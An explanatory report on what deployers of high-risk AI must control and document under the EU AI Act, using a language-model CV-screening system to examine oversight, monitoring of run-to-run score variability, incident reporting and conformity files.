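# What deployers of high-risk AI must control and document under the EU AI Act, and whether variable systems can be shown to conform

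## Deployers, high-risk systems and the dates that apply

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts start to apply in stages, the last in August 2028. The law regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk: a short list of banned practices, high-risk uses that are lawful under strict conditions, uses with limited risk, and a large remainder with minimal or no risk. Most of the detailed obligations concern high-risk systems and bind both the companies that build them and the organisations that use them. An employer or a bank can therefore have duties under the Act even if it has never developed any software.

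Article 3 defines the key terms. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the law, shows them as they stand after the amendments of July 2026. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act applies to providers anywhere in the world if they sell into the EU or if someone uses the system's output there.

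The intended purpose of a system is the use for which the provider designed it, as described in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material, including advertising. A provider that markets a tool for ranking job applicants therefore cannot disclaim that purpose in the terms of service.

Conformity assessment is the process of showing whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, such as those for documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For most of the systems discussed below, the provider does this itself.

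This report uses the term "run-to-run variability", which does not come from the Act, for differences in output when the same system gets the same input more than once. Language models are prone to it because they compute a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software around them usually picks among the likely fragments at random. Two runs over the same document can therefore produce different sentences and sometimes a different verdict.

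### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a safety component of a product covered by the EU product safety laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. AI in robot-assisted surgery is a typical example. The second is when the system's intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. That annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the listed uses count, such as scoring exams, rating a person's creditworthiness or sorting CVs.

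Article 6(3) contains an exemption that the Commission calls the filter. Under it, an Annex III system is not classed as high-risk if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The filter never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work. The provider decides whether the filter applies, but it must document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can demand to see the assessment.

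The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate all this with examples. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission published them for comment on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The draft status matters less for CV screening than it might elsewhere, because Annex III itself covers systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates.

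### The employer and its CV-screening system

Suppose a private company in the EU receives several hundred applications for each office job it advertises. It subscribes to a screening system from a software firm, which rents access to a large AI developer's language model instead of training its own. For each applicant, the system puts the CV and the job description in a prompt, and the model returns a score out of 100 with a short justification. Recruiters see a ranked list and start reading at the top, though they can overrule any score.

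Here the software firm is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and the developer of the language model is a supplier to the provider. Under the amended Article 25(4), the supplier and provider must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to meet its obligations. The employer will usually have no contract with the model's developer, and it learns only what the provider tells it about the model.

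Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI systems for the recruitment or selection of people. On its service desk site, the European Commission gives an example nearly identical to this one, a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores, fit categories or a list of the top five candidates. The Commission treats the tool as high-risk even though recruiters keep full discretion to override it, because the scores are a primary input to the decision.

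A recruiter's involvement does not change that result. The European Commission reasons in the draft guidelines that classification depends on the tool's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot alter. The filter does not help either, because the Commission does not accept scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task, or a specific evaluation of a case as merely preparatory. Predicting from a CV how well someone would do a job also looks very much like profiling, which would by itself rule out the filter.

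The Commission gives examples of other recruitment software that is exempt, including a system that organises the contents of CVs in a searchable database, one that checks professional accreditations against official registers, and one that schedules interviews. Splitting the screening system into such components would not exempt it, because the Commission treats components as a single system if together they materially influence a decision about a person. The same applies to AI agents that act in combination.

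The employer's position also depends on having bought a system made for this job. If its recruiters had pasted CVs into a general chatbot whose provider had clearly and consistently ruled out such use, the employer would have changed the chatbot's intended purpose. Under Article 25(1), it could then have to meet the much heavier obligations of a provider.

### The postponed dates

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates.

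According to its recitals, the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law, the dates were postponed because the harmonised standards, common specifications, official guidance and national supervisory authorities were all late. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that, once cited in the Official Journal, give providers who follow them a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Recital 40 concludes that keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs without justification. The new dates stay fixed even if the standards are late again; the recital only urges the Commission to have its supporting measures ready in time.

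The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Those sections contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems, and the duties of providers and deployers, including the duty to keep a system within its instructions and to monitor it. Four articles that matter to a deployer lie elsewhere in the Act:

- Article 72 obliges providers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale.
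- Article 73 obliges providers to report serious incidents, a term that includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights and so could reach discriminatory screening.
- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer takes certain significant decisions about them on the basis of a high-risk system's output.
- Article 99 contains the rules on penalties.

Articles 72, 73 and 86 apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. The penalties chapter has applied since 2 August 2025. In principle, a rejected applicant could already demand an explanation from the employer under Article 86 in December 2026.

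The demand would probably fail. Article 6 determines which systems are legally high-risk, and for this purpose it does not apply until December 2027. The amended Article 111(2) also supports this conclusion. It exempts operators of high-risk systems that came onto the market before the new date from the whole Regulation except the bans in Article 5, unless the design later changes significantly. Every CV-screening system in use in 2026 fits that description. Recital 41 gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans under Article 72, a hint that legislators expected the monitoring to begin with the other high-risk rules three months later.

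The applicant also has an argument, because Article 86 refers directly to systems in Annex III, and the amending Regulation did not postpone the annex. This reading seems weaker, but that Regulation does not address the point. Article 99 is clearer, because a fine requires a breach of a duty that already applies. For now, the employer therefore mainly risks fines for banned practices, such as using AI to infer workers' emotions.

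### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) can keep a system outside the high-risk rules for years after December 2027. The exemption applies to "operators", which Article 3(8) defines to include deployers, so it would relieve both the provider and the employer of their duties.

Under Recital 39, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model lawfully came onto the EU market or into service. Later units of that type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. If the software firm sells its system to a first customer in March 2027, and the employer signs up for the same unchanged system in 2029, the employer is exempt. The rules would apply if the employer instead chose a competitor's system that works identically but first went on sale in January 2028.

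Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A town hall that uses such a system to screen applicants for clerical posts therefore has a final deadline that a private company does not have.

| First unit on the EU market | Design after 2 December 2027 | Private employer | Public authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2 December 2027 | No significant change | Outside the high-risk rules | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
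| Before 2 December 2027 | Significant change | Rules apply after the change | Rules apply after the change |
| On or after 2 December 2027 | Any | Rules apply | Rules apply |

The drafting is unclear in places. Article 111(2) refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", although different parts of that chapter have different dates; read with recital 40, it must mean 2 December 2027 for an Annex III system. The article removes the exemption after "significant changes" in design, while the recital grants it as long as the design "remains unchanged", so it is unclear whether a system keeps the exemption after a small change. The references to units, types and models also suit products such as lifts and pacemakers better than an online service that hundreds of customers reach through one installation.

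An employer that relies on the exemption depends on the provider, which knows when the first unit went on sale and decides when to update the system. The employer would need the date of first sale from the provider in writing. Few products built on a rented language model are likely to go for years without a change of model. If such a change counts as significant, an update that the employer did not request could bring the employer under the full set of duties. Whether a change of model counts is a hard question, closely related to the Act's separate concept of substantial modification.

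The exemption covers only the AI Act. Data protection law applies to the applicants' data however old the system is, and member states may keep or adopt rules that protect workers better. EU equality law also applies, and the draft guidelines cite the Court of Justice's *Feryn* judgment, in which an employer's public statement about whom it would not hire amounted to discrimination even though it had no formal recruitment under way.

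### A system that does not repeat itself

Once the rules apply, the provider must draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. It must also give the employer instructions for use and declare in them how well the system performs. The employer must follow those instructions when using the system.

Now suppose the employer invites everyone who scores 70 or more to an interview. An applicant's CV scores 72 on Monday. On Tuesday a recruiter resubmits the same CV against the same job description, and it scores 67, although nobody has changed the system. The applicant would get an interview based on Monday's score but not Tuesday's, and nothing in the provider's file distinguishes the two runs.

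Some people think the provider can truthfully declare how often scores move and by how much, since engineers have always described variable things by rates and ranges. Others think the Act takes its whole approach from the regulation of products whose behaviour stays the same after testing, and that a declaration of conformity for a system like this one certifies something that does not exist. The legislators did consider the issue to some degree. Recital 37 of the amending Regulation includes "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address, but it does not explain what a provider would have to write down to show that it had addressed that risk.

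## What a deployer must control while the system is in use

Article 26 sets out what a deployer must do once it uses a high-risk system. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the amendments of July 2026 left the article's wording unchanged, so the employer can already read the rules it will have to follow from 2 December 2027. But the wording is general, and there is no official interpretation of it yet. The European Union's amending Regulation put Article 26 on the list of subjects for Commission guidelines, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, an overview of the Commission's plans, includes guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers.

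Assume that the employer's CV-screening system first came onto the market after that date, so that the exemption for older systems does not apply.

### Use within the instructions

Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions for use. Telling recruiters to read the manual is unlikely to be enough. The definition of instructions for use, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, covers the information that the provider supplies about the system's intended purpose and proper use. It does not specify a format, so help pages and training slides could also count.

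Suppose the software firm's instructions limit the system to office jobs and to CVs in English or German, and describe the score as an aid for deciding which CVs to read first. As a technical measure, the employer could switch off scoring for warehouse vacancies. As an organisational measure, it could require recruiters to read the justification beside each score. It would also have to drop its rule of inviting everyone who scores 70 or more, because that rule sets a pass mark and the provider offers the score only as a reading order. If the instructions did not cover pass marks, Article 26(1) would probably not prohibit the rule.

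Some departures from the instructions can make the employer a provider. Under Article 25(1), a company becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, for example when a parent company offers the screening system to its subsidiaries under its own brand.

Using the CV scores to select staff for redundancy is harder to classify. Article 25(1)(c), the rule on changed purposes, covers only systems that were not high-risk before the change, and this system was already high-risk. The employer would breach Article 26(1) and might also become the provider if the new use counted as a substantial modification.

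### People who can overrule a score

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

How much these people can do depends largely on the provider, because Article 14 regulates the design of the system. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. It must also supply the system in a form that lets overseers do five things, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate:

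| What overseers must be able to do | What this could mean in CV screening |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A recruiter knows which jobs and languages the provider tested, and how far scores usually move between runs |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | The ranked list carries a reminder that a low rank may be wrong |
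| Interpret the output correctly | A recruiter can tell whether 72 and 67 reflect a real difference between two applicants |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A recruiter can invite an applicant who scored 40 |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | A manager can switch off scoring, and applications then arrive unranked |

A recruiter can judge whether a score of 72 is meaningfully different from 67 only if the provider has measured and disclosed how much scores usually vary between runs. The recital on human oversight, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, goes a little further than the article. It calls for mechanisms, where appropriate, that help overseers decide whether, when and how to intervene. For a variable system, one such mechanism could flag applicants whose rank changes a lot when the system runs twice.

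The employer could also resubmit CVs on its own initiative if the instructions allow it, but it would then need a rule about which score counts. Without one, a recruiter could resubmit a favoured candidate's CV until it scored well, and the final list would not show that this had happened.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises Article 14 as a list of things that oversight staff should be able to do. Read strictly, Article 14 requires the provider to supply a system that lets staff do these things, and Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose suitable staff. Neither provision sets a share of wrong scores that staff must catch, and experiments are needed to find out whether they catch any.

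The Act requires a second person to check a system's output only for remote biometric identification. Under Article 14(5), at least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. One recruiter is therefore enough to check a recruitment system's output.

The requirement of support may matter more than it seems. Recruiters who read from the top of the list will probably stop once they have enough candidates to interview, and they can overrule scores only on the CVs they open. If an unlucky run places an applicant 200th, that applicant gets no human oversight in practice. To reach that applicant, the employer would have to give recruiters time to read CVs further down the list, perhaps a random sample from the bottom half. The Act does not specify how much support is "necessary", and this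 seems to be one of the points where guidelines would help most.

The duty to train overseers is separate from the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. The July 2026 version requires them only to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, taking account of people's technical knowledge, their experience and the context of use. They do not have to guarantee a specific level of literacy for any individual. According to recital 8 of the amending Regulation, the stricter duty did not suit all types of companies and burdened smaller ones in particular.

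This change leaves the oversight requirements intact. A short course on language models might satisfy Article 4 for a line manager who occasionally looks at the ranked list, but the recruiter who oversees the system still needs the competence and training that Article 26(2) requires. If that recruiter does not understand the scores, the employer cannot rely on the course as a defence.

### Notice to workers and applicants

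Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace, following any procedures under EU or national law. Outside applicants are not yet its workers, so in recruitment this duty matters mainly when existing staff apply for internal posts. National law may require an employer that has a works council to do more than inform it.

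Article 26(11) covers outside applicants. It requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to inform those people that they are subject to the system. The duty applies even when a recruiter makes the final decision. The non-binding summary in the European Commission's *Article 26* also describes the duty as covering AI-assisted decisions.

The paragraph does not prescribe the form or timing of the notice. A clear sentence on the application page would presumably be enough, and it makes sense to show it before people submit their CVs. The employer does not have to disclose the score, explain how the system works or mention that a second run could produce a different result. An applicant who scored 67 on Tuesday therefore learns that the employer uses AI, but has no reason to suspect that the score depended on the day.

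### Data under the employer's control

Article 26(4) requires the deployer to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the system's intended purpose, to the extent that the deployer controls them. Input data are the data on which the system bases its output. In the example, they include both the CV and the job description.

Applicants write their own CVs, but the employer controls which file formats it accepts and which software converts scanned documents to text. If that software drops the right-hand column of a two-column CV, the system scores an incomplete CV, and the employer is responsible for the missing text. The employer also writes the job description. An outdated requirement copied from an old advertisement is irrelevant data, and the system will mark applicants down for not meeting it. The employer may also need to remove photographs and dates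 of birth, unless the job depends on them.

"Representative" is an odder word here, because it normally describes a sample rather than a single CV. The most sensible reading is that the CVs and job descriptions an employer submits should, taken together, resemble those the provider designed the system for. If the system was built for office jobs in two languages and half the applicants sent CVs in a third, such as Polish, the employer's input would fail this test. The employer can check this only if the provider has described the intended CVs and job descriptions in enough detail.

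Keeping the inputs stable also makes differences between scores easier to interpret. If a recruiter rewords the job description between Monday and Tuesday, the difference between 72 and 67 may come from the new wording, so the employer can no longer treat it as run-to-run variability. Using one fixed version of the job description for each vacancy avoids this problem with almost no effort.

### Monitoring against the provider's description

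Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the provider sets the standard for that monitoring. Where relevant, the deployer must also pass information to the provider for the provider's own monitoring under Article 72. An employer using hiring software, for example, may see a few hundred scores per vacancy, but the provider can combine reports from all its customers and might spot a pattern that none of them could find alone.

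How much monitoring a deployer must do depends on the provider's instructions. In one invented version, the software firm declares that two runs on the same CV and job description differ by no more than 3 points in 95% of cases. It asks customers to resubmit 50 archived CVs every month and to get in touch if more than five of the scores move by more than 3 points. The employer should then expect two or three of the 50 scores to move that far, so the 5-point gap between Monday and Tuesday is unusual but no cause for alarm on its own. If nine scores move that far, the employer has evidence that the system is not behaving as declared and knows to contact the firm.

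In the other version, the firm writes only that scores come from an AI model, may vary and need human review. Gaps of 5 and 40 points are both consistent with this description. The employer can resubmit CVs every month and file the results, but it will never find a deviation because no result would count as one. It would formally perform its duty without learning whether the system works as the provider intended.

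Instructions this sparse may well breach the provider's duty under Article 13 to declare performance and limits, but Article 26 gives the employer no right to demand better ones. The employer can ask for figures before it signs the contract, when it has the most bargaining power. It can also record the system's scores during the first month and use them as a baseline. It could then detect later changes in the system, but not whether the original behaviour was acceptable.

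If a financial institution is subject to internal governance requirements under EU financial services law, complying with them counts as fulfilling the monitoring obligation. Legislators presumably had credit scoring in mind, but the rule applies whatever the institution uses the system for. A bank that screens CVs seems to qualify, even though bank governance rules are unlikely to cover how far a job applicant's score may vary.

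The rule refers only to "the monitoring obligation". The duties to suspend a risky system and to report serious incidents are in the same subparagraph, but they are hard to describe as monitoring, so a bank would be unwise to assume that the rule releases it from them.

### Checking for bias with sensitive data

A tool can keep within its declared range and still disadvantage one group of applicants. To detect this, an employer may need to know which group each applicant belongs to, but data protection law restricts the use of special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. The new Article 4a(2) permits deployers to process such data exceptionally, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. Before the amendment, the Act gave such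 permission only to providers of high-risk systems. According to Recital 9, the permission was extended because a deployer's own actions can also cause bias.

The permission comes with six conditions:

- The employer cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits re-use of the data technically and applies up-to-date security measures, including pseudonymisation.
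- It controls and documents who has access.
- It does not transfer the data to other parties or let them see it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records of processing explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The condition on other data is quite demanding for a CV screener. An employer can submit fictitious CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores, without using data on anyone's real ethnicity. The employer would have to explain why that test was inadequate before asking real applicants for their ethnicity. One good reason could be that real CVs also differ in subtler ways, such as gaps in employment or schools attended.

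The employer could compare scores across groups on its own computers, but the ban on sharing would prevent it from sending the software firm a spreadsheet that linked applicants to their ethnic origin. Sex and age are not special categories, so the employer can compare men's and women's scores under the ordinary data protection rules.

Article 4a(2) expressly creates no obligation to look for bias. But if the provider's instructions told customers to compare outcomes between groups every quarter, Article 26(1) and (5) would seem to oblige the employer to do so, and Article 4a(2) would give it the permission it might need. If the instructions are vague, the employer has the permission but no such duty. Article 4a is in a chapter of the Act that already applies, so the employer can apparently rely on it before December 2027.

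### When the employer must stop and whom it must tell

For most deviations, the deployer only has to inform the provider. Article 26(5) requires more when the deployer has reason to consider that using the system according to its instructions may result in a risk within the meaning of Article 79(1). The deployer must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system.

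The European Commission's *Article 79* takes its definition of risk from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, and narrows it to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under that law, a product presents a risk if it could harm protected interests more than is reasonable and acceptable given its intended purpose or normal conditions of use. A system with some potential for harm can therefore stay in use.

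Whether ordinary run-to-run variability crosses this line is debatable. The difference between the Monday and Tuesday scores determines whether someone gets an interview, and an employer cannot easily justify it to the applicant. But human recruiters are also inconsistent, and a spread that the provider has measured and disclosed seems more acceptable than an unexpected one. The argument that the variability presents a risk is much stronger if one group's scores vary more than those of others, or if the variation tends to put that group's members at a disadvantage.

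The threshold for action is also low because the employer needs only a "reason to consider" that the system "may" present a risk, not proof that anyone has been harmed. The test applies even when the instructions declare no range. Under the thin instructions described above, an employer that saw the same CV score 80 and then 40 would still have a reason to ask whether it should stop using the system. The duty to suspend therefore still applies when instructions are vague, but the employer is less likely to run the comparison that triggers it.

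Article 26(5) does not explain how to suspend only part of a system's use, or when the employer may resume. An employer that finds a problem with German CVs might want to keep scoring English ones, but the duty refers to the use of "that system" as a whole. It is also unclear what should happen to applicants whom the system has already ranked. The cautious course is to have people read those CVs afresh. Reading several hundred applications at short notice is a lot of work, so an employer needs a plan for this before it starts using the system.

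Once the authority has sufficient reason to consider that the system presents a risk, it must evaluate compliance with all the Act's requirements and obligations, apparently including the employer's own. If it finds a breach, it can order corrective action, withdrawal or recall, normally with a deadline of no more than 15 working days. An employer that reports a suspected risk therefore exposes its own conduct to scrutiny, which may discourage some from reporting early.

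A serious incident triggers a different procedure. Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For a CV screener, the realistic case is a breach of fundamental rights. If the system marked down CVs that mentioned maternity leave and the employer rejected those applicants, the resulting sex discrimination would very probably qualify. A 5-point difference between two runs would not qualify by itself, because equality law requires a link to a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin.

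Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), makes a similar distinction in a non-binding guide to incident reporting. In one of its invented examples, a system that proposes financial aid for families suggests an amount out of line with past awards to similar families. An alarm built into the system alerts the deployer, who contacts the provider. AESIA considers it necessary to notify the authority if the system discriminates on grounds such as sex, race or disability. If a CV screener had no built-in alarm, the employer would have to find uneven results itself.

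When a deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. The provider must also send the authorities a formal report under Article 73. The Commission had to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025, and its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, under the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours, and a provider that has not answered within 24 hours counts as unreachable.

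In that case, Article 73 applies to the deployer with the necessary adjustments, and the employer must file the formal report itself. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the report as soon as the employer has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident involves critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". To meet a deadline, the employer may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

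A large employer might not expect the two-day limit to apply to it. AESIA quotes the whole rule, but its summary of the deadlines gives two days only for critical infrastructure. The law firm Latham & Watkins also includes widespread infringements, which are roughly breaches of EU law that harm the collective interests of people in several member states. A company that screens applicants in five countries with the same discriminatory system might well have two days to report rather than fifteen.

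AESIA also treats its family-aid system as one for which only fundamental rights incidents need reporting, simply because Annex III lists that use. Article 73(9) limits reporting in this way only where the provider already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, and an ordinary recruitment software firm usually does not. The difference will rarely matter in CV screening, where the incidents to expect are mostly breaches of fundamental rights, which must be reported either way.

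| Situation | Whom the employer informs | Time limit | Suspension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The system departs from its declared behaviour, with no sign of a risk | The provider, where relevant | None stated | Not required |
| Use as instructed may present a risk under Article 79(1) | The provider or distributor, and the authority | Without undue delay | Required |
| Serious incident | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately; 24 hours in the draft guidance | Required if the incident also points to a risk, as it usually will |
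| Serious incident, and the provider does not respond | The authorities, in a formal report under Article 73 | At most 2, 10 or 15 days | As in the row above |

This authority is normally national. The amended Article 75 gives the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, exclusive power over certain systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If the employer had bought its screening system directly from such a developer, the developer would report serious incidents to the AI Office, while the employer would remain under national supervision. In the example, the software firm rents its model from another company, so both the firm and the employer answer to national authorities.

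After the report, Article 73(6) requires an investigation, including a risk assessment and corrective action. The investigator must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before informing the authorities. If the employer has taken the provider's place, how much of this it can do is unclear. It can preserve its settings and job descriptions and, as long as the service still runs, resubmit the affected CVs several times to see whether the low scores recur. But it cannot inspect the model, and it may not know whether the software firm has changed the prompt or switched models since the incident. Its investigation would rely on the scores, the logs it has kept and any documents the provider gave it.

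## Which conformity documents exist and who must keep them

The provider of a CV-screening system writes the conformity file, keeps it and is responsible for its contents. An employer preparing for December 2027 does not have to compile one for the system it uses, and the Act gives deployers no right to read the provider's file. The employer receives a shorter document, the instructions for use, and must produce a few records of its own.

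| Document | Who produces it | Who keeps it, and for how long | Does a private employer need its own? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation | Provider | Provider, 10 years | No |
| EU declaration of conformity | Provider | Provider, 10 years | No |
| Instructions for use | Provider | Provider, 10 years, as part of the technical documentation | No, but it must follow the provider's |
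| Logs | The system, automatically | Whoever controls them, at least 6 months | Yes, if it controls them |
| Data protection impact assessment | Deployer | The Act sets no period | Almost certainly |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | The Act sets no period; the results go to the authority | Usually not |
| Registration of use | Public authorities | In the EU database | No |
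| Explanation of a decision | Deployer, on request | The Act sets no period | Yes |

### The provider's file

Article 11 obliges the provider to draw up technical documentation before it puts a high-risk system on the market, and to keep it up to date. The file must demonstrate that the system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and give authorities enough information to check this. Annex IV, which Osborne Clarke reproduces in its marked-up copy of the Act, sets out the minimum contents in nine points. These parts describe behaviour most directly:

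- the output the provider expects, and its quality
- the testing procedures, the metrics, and test reports with the date and signature of the people responsible
- the system's capabilities and limits, including its accuracy for particular groups of people
- an account of why the chosen performance metrics suit this system
- changes that the provider planned in advance, and relevant changes that it made later

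If the software firm has measured how much scores vary between runs, the results belong in those test reports. These results might be the most useful part of the file for the employer, but only the authorities can demand to see them.

Other outsiders may not have read these documents either. For employment systems, Article 43(2) requires internal control, in which the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation, and checks that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. No notified body, an outside organisation officially authorised to assess AI systems, takes part. The procedure therefore produces no independent certificate under the Act that the firm could give to an employer.

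Small and medium-sized providers may use a simplified form to present the Annex IV information, which the Commission still has to establish under Article 11. The July 2026 amendments extended this option to slightly larger companies, known as small mid-caps. A file that uses the form must still demonstrate compliance.

Ordinary software documentation can leave out much of the information needed to apply the Act. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) tested a program that searches a system's documentation for 44 facts that help to determine the system's legal position. When run on three documentation files from a public, open-source tool that ranks CVs, the program left 38 of the 44 facts unknown. This is weak evidence about commercial providers, because the tool's developers had not set out to write an Annex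 IV file, and some of the facts concern banned practices that they had no reason to mention. Still, the result suggests that a provider cannot simply relabel its existing developer notes as technical documentation.

The EU declaration of conformity under Article 47 is much shorter. In it, the provider identifies the system, states that it conforms with the Act and takes sole responsibility for that statement. If the system processes personal data, the provider must also state that the system complies with data protection law. The provider names any harmonised standards it used, then signs and dates the declaration. The declaration need not include performance figures, so the employer can learn from it who is responsible for the system but almost nothing about what the system does.

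The employer should be able to read the declaration in the EU database without asking the provider for it. Annex VIII requires providers to upload a copy when they register an Annex III system, along with the instructions for use for most systems. Under Article 49(4), only certain systems in law enforcement, migration and border control are registered in a non-public section. An employer could therefore compare the instructions for competing screening systems before buying one.

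Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation, the declaration and the records of its quality management system for ten years after the system goes on the market. The period does not restart when a customer signs up. If the firm launched its system in January 2028, the obligation would end in January 2038, even if the employer still used the same version in 2039. If the firm goes bankrupt before the period ends, each member state decides how the documents remain available to the authorities, but customers have no equivalent guarantee of access.

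### What the instructions for use must contain

Article 13 requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". Article 13(3) lists their minimum contents, about half of which describe how the system behaves.

| Point | Required information | Possible entry for the CV-screening system | Describes behaviour? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | The provider's identity and contact details | Name and address of the software firm | No |
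| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | Ordering applications for office jobs | No |
| (b)(ii) | Accuracy and its metrics, robustness and cybersecurity, with known circumstances that may affect them | Agreement with experienced recruiters; lower accuracy on scanned CVs | Yes |
| (b)(iii) | Known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks | Lower scores for people with career breaks | Yes |
| (b)(iv) | Where applicable, features that help to explain an output | The justification beside each score | Partly |
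| (b)(v) | When appropriate, performance for particular people or groups | Accuracy for applicants over 50 | Yes |
| (b)(vi) | When appropriate, specifications for input data, or other relevant information about the data sets used | Accepted languages and file formats | No |
| (b)(vii) | Where applicable, information for interpreting the output | The smallest gap between two scores that means anything | Yes |
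| (c) | Changes planned at the initial conformity assessment, if any | A move to a newer language model, within stated limits | Yes |
| (d) | Human oversight measures | Advice to read a sample of low-ranked CVs | No |
| (e) | Computing resources, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | How often the firm updates the service | No |
| (f) | Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs | How to export scores and what each field means | Yes, by making past behaviour readable |

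No point mentions run-to-run variability by name. The closest are (b)(ii), on accuracy and robustness, and (b)(vii), on interpretation. A firm could report one accuracy figure and leave the employer unable to tell whether the same CV would get the same result twice.

For instance, suppose two systems sort CVs into "suitable" and "unsuitable", and both agree with expert recruiters 85% of the time. The first gets the same 85 CVs out of 100 right on every run. The second has an 85% chance of being right about each CV on each run, independently of the others. If an employer runs every CV twice, the first system always gives the same result both times. The second does so only when it is right twice or wrong twice, which happens with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%. About a quarter of applicants would therefore get two different results from the second system, although its declared accuracy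 is the same as the first's. Declared accuracy doesn't show per-case consistency, meaning how often repeated runs on one case give the same decision. Whether the Act requires providers to declare per-case consistency is disputed.

The qualifications in Article 13(3) also leave room for argument. The provider must report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", though it would probably be appropriate for any recruitment system. Point (c) applies only if the provider planned any changes. If the instructions list none and the provider later replaces the language model, the employer at least knows that the provider had not announced this change.

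Online instructions can change without notice, so the employer needs to save a dated copy of each version. Otherwise it may be unable to show which limits applied when the system produced a particular score.

### Logs, and who controls them

Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk systems that automatically record events in logs, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after sale and in use. The article specifies minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, including the start and end time of each use, but not for CV screening.

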